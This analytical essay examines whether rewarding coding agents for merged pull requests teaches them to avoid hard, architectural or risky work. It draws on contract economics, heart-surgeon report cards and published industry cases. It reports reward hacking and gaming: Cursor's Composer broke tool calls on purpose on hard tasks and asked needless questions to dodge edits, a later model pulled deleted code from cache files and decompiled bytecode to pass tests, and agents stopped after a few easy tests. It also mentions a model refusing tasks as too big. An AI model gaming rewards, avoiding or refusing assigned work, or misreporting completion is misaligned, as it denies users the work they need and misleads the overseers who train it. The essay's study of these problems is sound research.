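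*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme version. The researchers trained a small model on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model almost stopped answering, even on questions it still got right 94 to 97 percent of the time when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. Losses on the hard questions had evidently lowered its general tendency to answer. A larger model stopped answering just as quickly, abstained for about 6,000 steps and then mostly recovered.

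A similar collapse is possible in the two-task example. With equal numbers of both tasks and a penalty of 3, the average submission loses 0.22. An agent that calculated perfectly would drop the performance fixes and keep the documentation, which still earns 0.36 per attempt. A trained agent that didn't separate the two tasks well could stop submitting either. This is an inference from question answering, where the models that Che and colleagues trained decided with their first word whether to answer. A coding agent decides whether to submit after a long stretch of work, when it has much more information.

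The size of the penalty may stop mattering during training. A common method samples a group of attempts at the same task and rescales the rewards within the group. Che and colleagues show that once a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, only the sign of the reward matters, and every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. The threshold then moves to 0.5. In the example, training would start to encourage performance fixes at 0.55 even if the developer had set a penalty of 3 to discourage them.

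### When someone else picks the task

When a user assigns the performance fix, the agent can no longer gain from the 29-point difference, but it still chooses how much to do. Say a page is slow because it loads its data with hundreds of separate database queries. A full fix would restructure how the page gets its data, while a partial fix would store the results of the slowest query for a few minutes. Suppose reviewers would merge the full fix 55 percent of the time and the partial one 65 percent of the time (these numbers are also invented). The same formula applies, with the two versions in place of the two tasks. If the agent starts out equally likely to choose either version, the log-odds of choosing the partial fix grow by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 per step, about a third of the increase for documentation.

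But an assigned task gives the reviewer something to check the result against. If the user asked for a page that loads in under a second and it still takes three seconds after the partial fix, the user may well close the pull request. Suppose that lowers the partial fix's chance of a merge to 20 percent. The push then reverses and favours the full fix by 0.175 per step, which is stronger than the push toward documentation in the original example. So for assigned work, a merge reward encourages doing too little only where reviewers can't see what is missing or don't mind.

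A closure penalty gives the agent back some choice of task, because it can avoid submitting work on a task it was assigned. With a penalty of 2, the full fix has an expected reward of −0.35, so the agent does better by handing the task back with a question or reporting that it couldn't finish.

### What economists found about pay by results

Economists studied much the same problem in employees decades before anyone trained a coding agent. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that many jobs pay a fixed wage, even where an employer could measure some of the results, because paying for one activity draws attention away from the others. One example is the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores, in which critics argued that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

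Their clearest result concerns a home contractor who divides attention between care over details, which no one can measure, and finishing on time, which the homeowner can. The contractor's effort depends only on the total attention given to the job. If finishing on time earns a bonus, a minute spent on care takes as much effort as a minute spent on speed but earns nothing. The contractor therefore stops taking care altogether, however small the bonus. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract has no bonus.

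When an agent is assigned a pull request, a merge reward can encourage it to work on what a reviewer sees before merging, such as a short diff, passing tests and a convincing description. The reward gives the agent no reason to work on anything that shows up only later, such as whether a page stays fast with ten times as many users.

The complete neglect in the contractor example comes from the assumption that attention to one activity is a perfect substitute for attention to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider activities that help each other, where paying for one can increase both. Running the tests is an example in coding, since it makes a merge more likely and usually improves the change. A merge reward does the most harm on tasks where an unfinished change can look finished.

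*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) fits the choice between documentation and performance work more closely. It analyses performance measures that differ from what the employer wants. In the two-task example, the developer can count merges of both kinds perfectly, but rewarding those counts still favours the wrong kind. The paper shows that pay based on such a measure generally falls short of the best possible incentives, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the employer's goal.

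The relationship between merges and value can be pictured as the angle between two arrows on a graph, with documentation on one axis and performance work on the other. Merges per hour of each kind of work form the arrow (10.08, 0.55), which points almost straight along the documentation axis. Value per hour forms the arrow (10.08, 16.5), which leans toward performance work. The angle between them is about 55 degrees. In the standard version of this model, where the cost of effort rises with its square, the best payment per merge can deliver a share of the achievable net benefit equal to the squared cosine of this angle, or 32 percent. Doubling the reward for every merge would lengthen the first arrow but leave the angle unchanged.

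*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites a car repair example that Baker and two co-authors gave in 1994. A shop that pays mechanics for completed repairs encourages them to find repairs that customers don't need. The shop can count completed repairs more easily than it can tell whether a diagnosis was honest.

### How much of this applies to a trained model?

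Employees have their own goals, and the economic models assume that pay has to compete with them. An AI system's goal is set by its designer, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a seemingly critical difference. They argue that a conflict still arises once the reward differs from what people want. The softmax derivation supports their argument, since its agent has no private goal and still shifts toward documentation.

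An agent doesn't get tired or bored, so it lacks the contractor's reason for cutting corners, but it does have a limit on time, computation or the amount of text it can process in one run. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, base their version of the economic argument on such a limit. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the reward covers only some of them, and that training makes the system behave as if it were dividing a fixed budget to earn more reward. Under these assumptions, the system puts too little of its budget into the unrewarded dimensions.

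The conclusion is almost built into the assumptions, and the argument doesn't show how large the shortfall is. In Wang and Huang's model, one parameter sets how much behaviour follows the reward and how much it follows the designer's actual aims, which the system may have learned from other training. If the reward has little influence, the distortion is small. They also accept that effort on a rewarded dimension can improve an unrewarded one, as running the tests does.

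The explanation doesn't need risk aversion, which plays a large part in the economics of pay. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so an agent doesn't avoid a performance fix merely because the outcome is uncertain. This doesn't weaken the contractor result or Baker's argument, because both hold for people who are indifferent to risk.

The training equivalent of a fixed wage is to give every pull request the same reward, whatever happens to it. Then p1 − p2 would be zero, and the agent would learn nothing from its merges. It would keep its habits from earlier training. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that employees on a fixed wage will still do a reasonable amount of work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that, for AI systems, it can be better not to reward something easy to measure when other important results can't be rewarded. Leaving merges out of training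 might therefore be better than rewarding them if the coding agent is already fairly good.

People and trained models also differ in how quickly they respond. An employee can read a new contract and change plans the same day, whereas a policy learns only from the options it tries. If an agent picks documentation just 1 percent of the time, π1 × π2 is about 0.01, and the push toward documentation is initially 25 times weaker than if the agent picked both options equally often, when the product is 0.25. A company might train such an agent on merges for a long time and see no shift. Reversing a learned preference is slow for the same reason. Once the agent picks documentation 99 percent of the time, a corrected reward that favoured performance fixes by the same 0.29 would also start with a push 25 times weaker, because the agent would hardly ever try one.

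## Has a coding agent trained on user feedback learned to avoid risky work?

At least one coding agent has. Cursor trained its Composer model on users' reactions, and the model learned two ways of avoiding tasks it was likely to get wrong, according to the company's own post by Jackson and colleagues. (Cursor has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Composer's rewards came from edits and conversations, not merges, but no public case comes closer to showing how an agent responds when its users' behaviour sets the reward.

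### How Cursor turns reactions into rewards

Coding models train mostly on simulated tasks, but developers are much harder to simulate than their computers. Cursor therefore also trains on real sessions. It releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users, and the editor records how they respond to the model's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small chunks of text), converts the users' responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. It then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

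The speed of this five-hour cycle matters for training because users' reactions are most informative when they concern the version Cursor is about to update. Training on reactions to an older version is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Jackson and colleagues don't publish the reward formula, but they say part of it depends on the model's edits. They also report an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. After training, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13 percent less often, and response times fell by 10.3 percent.

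Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe similar measures that Cursor uses to test its harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the project after fixed periods. Another is user satisfaction, which a language model judges from the user's next message. Moving on to a new feature suggests that the user was satisfied, while pasting in an error report suggests the opposite. Cursor may or may not also use these measures as training rewards.

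The share of code that survives has the same weakness as a merge rate that leaves out skipped tasks, because it doesn't count code the agent never wrote. The 2.28 percent improvement could therefore come from better edits or from fewer risky ones. Better edits are the likelier explanation because dissatisfied follow-ups also fell, and people who wanted code and got none would presumably complain. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how often each version edited code in the test.

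### Broken tool calls

A coding agent reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are short structured requests that the editor carries out. A call is invalid if the editor can't act on it, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Its agent, Composer, then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

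A model can learn a behaviour even when its training leaves out every example of it. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of succeeding at some hard task (all three numbers are invented). A proper attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes proper attempts at such tasks less probable. Because the probabilities of all options add up to 1, the alternatives become more probable, including broken calls. In a simple softmax policy with two options, discarding every example of one option has exactly the same effect as giving that option a reward of 0, which is better than −0.6.

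On an easy task with a 90 percent chance of success, a proper attempt earns 0.8 on average, so training reinforces it. The model therefore learns to break its calls mainly on hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce this habit without any intent, as it could the drift toward documentation.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. In the example, if a broken call earns −1 like a failed attempt, even a small chance of success makes a proper attempt the better choice.

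That fix works less well on long tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a later model, explains that one failed tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Cursor now adds a short hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next step. It then trains the model to produce the same probabilities without the hint as it did with it.

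### Questions instead of edits

The second exploit was harder to recognise. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because a bad edit lowered its reward but Cursor's reward had no penalty for unwritten code. For example, if a user asked for a change to how a shop calculates refunds, Composer could ask whether the change should cover gift cards instead of making an edit that might break something. The share of responses in which it edited anything fell steeply.

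Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward that means "the incentive never reverses". No matter how rarely Composer edited, asking a question was still safer than making an edit that looked risky. A large closure penalty creates a similar incentive, since an agent then does best by submitting nothing.

Unlike a broken tool call, a clarifying question is often useful. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and not to edit code too eagerly, so a flat penalty on questions would have created a new problem. Through monitoring, the company noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward, though it hasn't said what the new rule is. The editing rate then stabilised, which is fairly good evidence that the original reward had caused the decline.

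This evidence matters because agents also avoid work for reasons with no known link to a reward. As one model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up, Heule and Katz saw it start to refuse work on the grounds that the task seemed too big. They reduced the problem by changing the model's instructions.

A company can also miss this avoidance if it tests only for unwanted edits. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists an "eager editing" evaluation, which checks how the model responds to questions where it should leave the code alone. A model that never edited code would presumably do very well on it. It would fail other Cursor tests, but a model that avoids only the riskiest edits might pass most of them.

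### Do real users make exploits easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. Each attempted exploit therefore becomes something like a bug report on the training system. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

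The last point is true, but both exploits arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Unnecessary questions may well have annoyed users, but this didn't stop the decline in editing. Cursor found the decline by monitoring. A single user would have had trouble spotting it, since one question about gift cards looks sensible and the pattern appears only across many sessions. Users are probably much better at noticing broken code than work that an agent has quietly avoided.

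Composer 2.5 later found exploits in simulated training too. In one type of task, Cursor removes a feature from a project and rewards the model for rebuilding it so that the tests pass. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these exploits too, using monitoring tools, which weakens the case that exploits get caught because real users are involved.

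The exploits in simulated and live training differ in kind, in a way that fits the rewards. A model earns no reward for leaving a simulated task undone, so Composer 2.5 found shortcuts to the answer. In live training, leaving work undone let Composer avoid a penalty. These are only four examples from one company, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

### Code completion

Cursor's code completion model, Tab, suggests the next few characters or lines while a developer types. Its choice is simpler than Composer's, because it can either suggest something or show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained Tab on which suggestions users accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. Like the closure penalty, this reward sets a minimum chance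 of success. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so Tab should show one only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor wants Tab to show nothing below that point because bad suggestions interrupt people.

This simplified reward does not depend on how much a suggestion would help. If a user would accept a closing bracket 90 percent of the time and a ten-line function 20 percent of the time, the bracket earns 0.65 on average and the function loses 0.05. Tab would then learn to hold back the function, even though it would save far more typing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion.

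GitHub had the same concern about Copilot. According to its article *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". It now also optimises for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code. GitHub presents the bias as a risk and gives no measurements of suggestions becoming shorter. An early version trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite problem. It favoured long completions and padded them with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused the padding, but the episode suggests that rewarding larger contributions can produce longer code that isn't more useful.

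Figures from both companies give a rough idea of what a more selective model achieves. GitHub reports results for three 2025 releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature that proposes changes to existing code. Combining the change in suggestions shown with the change in acceptance rate gives the change in the total number accepted, assuming that the percentages are relative changes and that usage stayed the same:

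| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | about +1% |
| Copilot next edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| Copilot next edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| Copilot next edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4.5% |

In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by roughly a quarter while the number of accepted suggestions barely changed or fell. Users still benefited because they had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore. But anyone who looked only at the acceptance rate would have greatly overestimated the increase in useful code.

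Tab is the only model in the table whose developers say they trained it on whether users accepted its suggestions. GitHub used another language model as the grader when it trained its next-edit model with reinforcement learning, and it deliberately made the May version offer fewer suggestions after developers complained of too many.

In its first attempt at the feature, GitHub trained a model on internal pull requests, and the model was so cautious that it often suggested nothing. GitHub attributes this to the data. Pull requests show finished changes but not the intermediate edits, so the model had little to learn from about unfinished code. GitHub doesn't describe any reward for merges in that training, so the result doesn't show that rewarding merges makes a model cautious.

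### Stopping after a few easy tests

An agent can also start a task but stop too early. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports seeing this while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agents reasoned about which tests an evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones and declared the task done as soon as those passed. They left unusual cases untested and didn't meet the real requirement. Fu cites a similar example from DeepMind, in which an agent tests only that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

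Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agents didn't tamper with tests or write the expected answers into the code. They did just enough to satisfy an imagined grader. Fu says the cause is unclear and the problem tends to get worse in larger, more capable models. Forcing the agent to keep working or training it on better examples can help a lot, according to Fu. This is one practitioner's observation, not a controlled experiment, and it doesn't involve user feedback or merges, so it isn't evidence that either one teaches agents to stop early.

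### Could a merge reward have the same gaps?

Composer's exploits are direct evidence that an agent rewarded for its edits can learn to avoid risky work, but for a merge reward there is only an argument from incentives. Both exploits depended on a penalty for failing and a way to keep the failure from counting. A plain merge reward seems to have neither, since an agent gets 0 whether it submits nothing or has its pull request closed.

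But training often subtracts a baseline, or expected reward, from each reward. Suppose the baseline is 0.7 for every task. With the merge rates from the earlier example, documentation earns 0.84 − 0.7 = 0.14 on average and a performance fix earns 0.55 − 0.7 = −0.15. If the developer discards runs that never produce a pull request, much as Cursor discarded broken tool calls, submitting nothing again counts as a reward of 0. Training would then push the agent to keep submitting documentation and stop submitting performance fixes. If the developer instead scores those runs as 0 before subtracting the baseline, they earn −0.7, so submitting a performance fix is better than submitting nothing.

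## Would a merge-rewarded agent avoid hard or architectural work?

An agent rewarded for merges would probably avoid hard or architectural work wherever reviewers accept a smaller change instead. Nobody has published a test of this, so it is an inference from the incentives. Agents today often copy code where a good programmer would restructure it, but they also make many changes that span several files. There is no public evidence that a merge reward caused either pattern.

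### Three ways around one bug

In the web shop that shows Australian customers the wrong delivery date, the checkout, invoices and reminder emails might each convert times in their own way and all make the same mistake. A full repair would put the conversion into one shared module and change all three to use it.

An agent that works from a list of open issues could skip a hard task and take an easier one, such as correcting a page of documentation. Merge rates differ a lot between types of task, so a merge reward gives the agent a clear reason to do this. The avoidance is also hard to spot, because bugs often stay open for good reasons, and someone would have to compare many of the agent's choices to notice that it never picks bugs that involve several modules.

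If a user assigns the bug, the agent could decline or defer it. It might report that the change is too big for one session, or ask whose time zone the dates should follow, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Under a plain merge reward, the agent gains nothing by doing this. It gains only if pull requests closed without merging are penalized, or if the developer discards runs that end without a pull request.

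The agent could also do a narrower version of the task, such as adding a rule to the checkout that moves the date by one day for Australian addresses. The user sees the right date and merges the change, which earns the full reward. The dates are still wrong in invoices and emails, and at checkout for customers in New Zealand. For assigned work, this is the most likely kind of avoidance, because the patch counts as a success in the data. A narrow fix can also be the right choice, for example when the shop has a big sale the next day.

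Hard work and architectural work overlap, but a merge reward discourages them for different reasons. A crash that happens only when two customers pay in the same millisecond may take days to diagnose, even if the fix is only two lines. An agent could learn to avoid such bugs because its attempts often fail. The time-zone repair is architectural, meaning it changes how parts of the program fit together, but it may not be especially hard for a good agent. An agent could learn to avoid it even if every attempt were flawless, because people may still hesitate to merge it.

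### Why architectural work is exposed

Someone has to review all four modules of the time-zone repair now, but much of the benefit comes months later, when a developer adds a delivery calendar and the dates are already right. The review work makes this pull request less likely to be merged, while the benefit goes to later pull requests, which may come from other agents or people.

As an invented example, suppose four module owners each approve the full repair 85 percent of the time, independently of each other. All four then approve it only 52 percent of the time, though real owners tend to agree, so the true figure would probably be higher. Suppose, then, that maintainers merge the full repair 50 percent of the time and the one-day rule 80 percent of the time, and that later changes involving dates have an 85 percent chance of being merged with the repair in place and 75 percent without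 it. Attempting the repair instead of the rule gives up 0.30 expected merges now and adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for each later change, so the agent makes up the loss after six later changes.

If training scores each pull request separately, the agent gets no credit for those later merges. Even with 100 later changes, when the repair would add five merges for a loss of 0.30, training would still favour the one-day rule. An agent rewarded for all its merges over several weeks could in principle learn to make the repair. But with ten later changes, the repair's net advantage is only 0.2 merges, while chance typically moves the total by more than one merge from run to run, so the agent would need a great many runs to learn this.

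The repair also combines restructuring with a bug fix. *Refactoring Runaway*, a 2026 paper on agents that restructure code while fixing issues, cites earlier findings that such combinations take more effort to review.

### What agents refactor now

Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing what the code does. If agents already avoided architectural work, their refactoring should consist mostly of small tidying. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 14,998 agent commits to Java projects and found that 26 percent stated an intention to refactor. They sorted the individual edits in those commits into three levels and compared them with earlier data on people:

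| Level of edit | Example | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Renaming a method, moving a class | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium | Moving part of a method into a new one | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low | Renaming a variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

Agents make slightly more low-level edits, by about 3 percentage points. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) describes agents' refactoring as skewed toward low-level changes, which is too strong for a gap of that size. The levels are also a poor measure of architectural work. An edit counts as "high-level" if it changes only the parts of a class or method visible to other code, so a simple renaming can qualify.

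Agents and people differ much more in their reasons for refactoring. Removing duplicated code was the main reason for 1.1 percent of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7 percent for people, and making code reusable was the main reason for 4.6 percent, compared with 12.9 percent. One would expect these reasons for work like the shared time-zone module. However, the human figures come from a separate survey of Microsoft developers by Kim and colleagues, while a language model assigned the agents' reasons from commit messages and similar data. The model tended to use "maintainability" as a catch-all and applied it to 52.5 percent of the agents' commits, which may include some work on duplication.

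Agents' refactoring commits usually had little effect on design. Horikawa and colleagues counted design smells, patterns in code that often indicate a poor design, before and after each commit, and the median change was zero. Agents do sometimes carry out structural work, though. A few commits removed many smells, and edits that split up large classes did the most to reduce the size and complexity of those classes.

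It is unclear how much of this was the agents' choice. Codex made 89 percent of the commits, and developers may have asked it for routine cleanup. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes experienced developers who decide when and what to refactor, then hand the mechanical part to an agent. One developer leaves all refactoring to agents, including removing duplicated code and restructuring files.

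Maintainers don't seem to object to refactoring in general. According to *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), they merged 322 of 438 refactoring pull requests, or 73.5 percent, including open ones in the total. That is close to the 71.5 percent that Ehsani and colleagues found across all types of task. A merge reward therefore may not push agents away from refactoring overall. But it could push them to rename variables instead of redesigning modules, and they would still appear to be refactoring as much as before.

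### Copying instead of restructuring

The clearest evidence that agents neglect structure comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps. At each step, the agent receives new requirements and must extend the code it wrote earlier, without seeing the tests.

One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite. The requirements specify only the tool's behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design.

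Orlanski and colleagues measure how far complexity piles up in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its line count, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 12 and four 25-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120 and each small one has a mass of 3 × 5 = 15, so erosion is 120 / 180, or 0.67.

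Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 across 473 open-source Python repositories. Even hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars averaged 0.33. Erosion rose during 77 percent of the agents' attempts and over the history of 53 percent of the repositories. The comparison is loose, because the agents were writing new programs from scratch in a handful of steps, while the repositories had grown over many commits.

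The details closely resemble the time-zone example. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines because the agent wrote a nearly identical block of code for each of seven options. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes an older case in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function for reading numbers. When the next step required the program to accept an unknown value, X, the agent copied the whole function into a 75-line variant, although one extra parameter would have been enough. It added more than 4,500 lines over the remaining steps without combining the two functions.

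Copying is less serious than the one-day rule because the copied code can still do everything the user asked. But a reviewer who tests only the behaviour would miss both.

Agents can write better-structured code when prompted to. The standard prompt told them only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5, the best-performing model, and from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4. Poor structure was therefore partly a default rather than a limit on ability, so a reward could strengthen or weaken it. Quality still declined over the steps in most cases.

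The cleaner code didn't pass more tests, though. GPT 5.5 passed every test at 14.8 percent of the steps with the standard prompt and 9.2 percent with the stricter one. Either good structure helps only after more than eight steps, or the extra instructions distracted the agent. Either way, a reward based on short-term success would have favoured the messier code.

More capable models don't always write better-structured code. Erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. All of these models have successors, which may behave differently.

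*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) tested four sets of instructions on two architectures and found that a prompt's effect on code structure depended on which architecture the agent was changing. In one architecture, none of the instructions changed the structure, but it did change when an AI reviewer judged whether related code belonged together. If merges depended on that kind of review, a merge reward would give agents an incentive to attend to structure.

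### Agents in established projects

The evidence of harm is much weaker in projects that already have an architecture and people looking after it. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java repositories that adopted coding agents with 77 similar ones that showed no sign of using them, from six months before adoption to six months after. It counted architectural smells, such as circular dependencies between packages.

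Adoption increased the amount of code by 12.8 percent but hardly changed the number of smells (+1.1 percent). Smells per line fell by 6.7 percent only because there were more lines. The 95 percent confidence interval for the number of smells runs from about −8 to +11 percent, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible. Six months is also a short time for architectural decay to develop.

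This result is evidence that agents don't quickly wreck the architecture of established projects. We can't infer much from it about avoidance, because an agent that never attempts the time-zone repair leaves the old problem in place without adding a circular dependency.

Agents routinely make architectural decisions when building something new. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, argue that agents choose frameworks, databases and ways of connecting services within seconds, usually without anyone reviewing those choices as architecture. As an illustration, they had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts, which produced programs of 141, 472 and 827 lines. The increase in length is not surprising, because one prompt asked for structured output and another for access to customer accounts. But none of this suggests that agents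 avoid architectural work. If they avoid anything, it is more likely to be revising an existing structure.

The strongest evidence against avoidance comes from performance fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* classified 46 percent of agents' fixes as architectural, compared with 27 percent in an earlier study of human fixes by Zhao and colleagues. But Zhao and colleagues started from issue reports in 13 projects they had chosen, while the agents' fixes came from pull requests in 582 repositories. So the agents may have worked on different problems, in projects with a different layout.

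"Architectural" also means less here than it usually does. It refers to a coordinated change to several related files, often with only one or two functions edited in each. One such fix replaced newly created random number generators with a shared one across 16 files, adding 32 lines and deleting 30. The 46 percent is therefore evidence that agents readily make changes across many files, but not that they redesign anything.

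The same study hints at how a merge reward would affect such changes. Single-file fixes made up 48 percent of the merged fixes and 39 percent of the rejected ones. After accounting for the size of the fix, the agent and the repository's history, the researchers found no detectable effect of scope. At least for performance fixes, maintainers don't seem much less likely to merge a change because it touches more files.

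Agents sometimes restructure code too much. *Refactoring Runaway* warns that agents fixing a bug may also change how methods are called, for no stated reason, and break the program. In the data of Horikawa and colleagues, 37 percent of the agents' refactoring edits were in commits that didn't mention refactoring. Training on merges might at first improve such an agent by discouraging unwanted restructuring, but the same reward would keep discouraging restructuring even when the project needs it.

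### Heart surgeons and their report cards

Surgeons are the best-studied case of people avoiding hard work because someone scores their results. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also named individual surgeons. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look worse than they were.

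Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used insurance records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to see whether hospitals began to select healthier ones. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital costs in the year before treatment. As a check, they looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, since hospitals can hardly choose who arrives in an emergency. These are the changes in average prior costs between 1990 and 1994:

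| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% |

Heart attack patients' health changed in much the same way everywhere, but surgeons in the two states with report cards began performing bypasses on healthier patients. In a fuller analysis, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by 3.7 to 5.3 percent relative to other states. The overall share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 percent, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients.

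In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Earlier studies of New York had reached the opposite conclusion, that report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues object that those studies counted only patients who had surgery. Suppose 90 patients each face a 2 percent risk of dying if they have the operation. Another 10 each face a 20 percent risk with the operation and a 40 percent risk without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 3.8 of the 100 die on average. If they turn away the 10 sickest, the death rate among patients who have surgery drops to 2 percent, but average deaths among all 100 rise to 5.8.

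Healthcare Economist's *do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that patients can also use report cards to choose a surgeon, which makes it harder to tell whether surgeons are selecting patients or the reverse. But patients moving between hospitals in the same state wouldn't make the state's bypass patients healthier on average. The article also reports that later work by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better care when report cards were public. A more basic weakness is that only two states had these report cards, so other changes there could explain part of the result.

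A merge rate that leaves out tasks the agent skipped has the same flaw as a surgical death rate that leaves out patients whom surgeons turned away. Both can improve while overall results get worse. The comparison fits best where an agent can choose an easier task or where skipped tasks don't count.

Adjusting for patients' illness didn't stop surgeons from selecting whom they treated. One explanation is that surgeons know things about their patients that the records don't show. An agent that has read the code may likewise know more about a task than whoever scores its difficulty. Another explanation is that surgeons fear for their reputations, which a few unlucky deaths can damage more than a few lucky survivals can repair. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no counterpart to that fear.

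The report cards had one good effect. Sicker heart attack patients more often went to teaching hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues used teaching status as a rough sign of quality. A software project could gain in a similar way if an agent passed the time-zone repair to a stronger agent or an experienced developer. But someone would have to know the repair was still needed. If the agent adds the one-day rule and a maintainer merges it, the issue is closed and nobody looks for a better fix.

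## Would it split one change into many?

An agent rewarded for each merge has a strong incentive to split its work if it can open several pull requests for one job. This is a prediction from the incentives, and nobody has published a case of a trained agent doing it. Pull requests have grown larger as developers have adopted agents. But people have gamed a reward based on the number of pull requests at least once, on a very large scale.

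### The arithmetic of splitting

Take a job that needs 400 lines, and suppose the chance that a maintainer merges a pull request depends only on its length:

chance of a merge = 0.9 × exp(−lines / 1000)

This function is purely illustrative, and it penalises long changes more heavily than the weak size difference in AIDev would suggest. Suppose also that the agent cuts the job into equal pieces and that maintainers decide on each piece independently:

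| | 1 pull request of 400 lines | 4 of 100 lines | 10 of 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a merge for each | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Expected merges | 0.60 | 3.26 | 8.65 |
| Expected merged lines | 241 | 326 | 346 |
| Chance that the whole job lands | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Splitting one change into ten pieces yields about 14 times as many merges. Being shorter raises each piece's chance of being merged by a factor of only 1.43, and the remaining factor of 10 comes from having ten pieces to merge instead of one. If maintainers ignored length and merged 90 percent of everything, ten pieces would still yield 9 merges on average, compared with 0.9 for one. So an agent rewarded for each merge gains from splitting even though size is only weakly linked to merging in real data.

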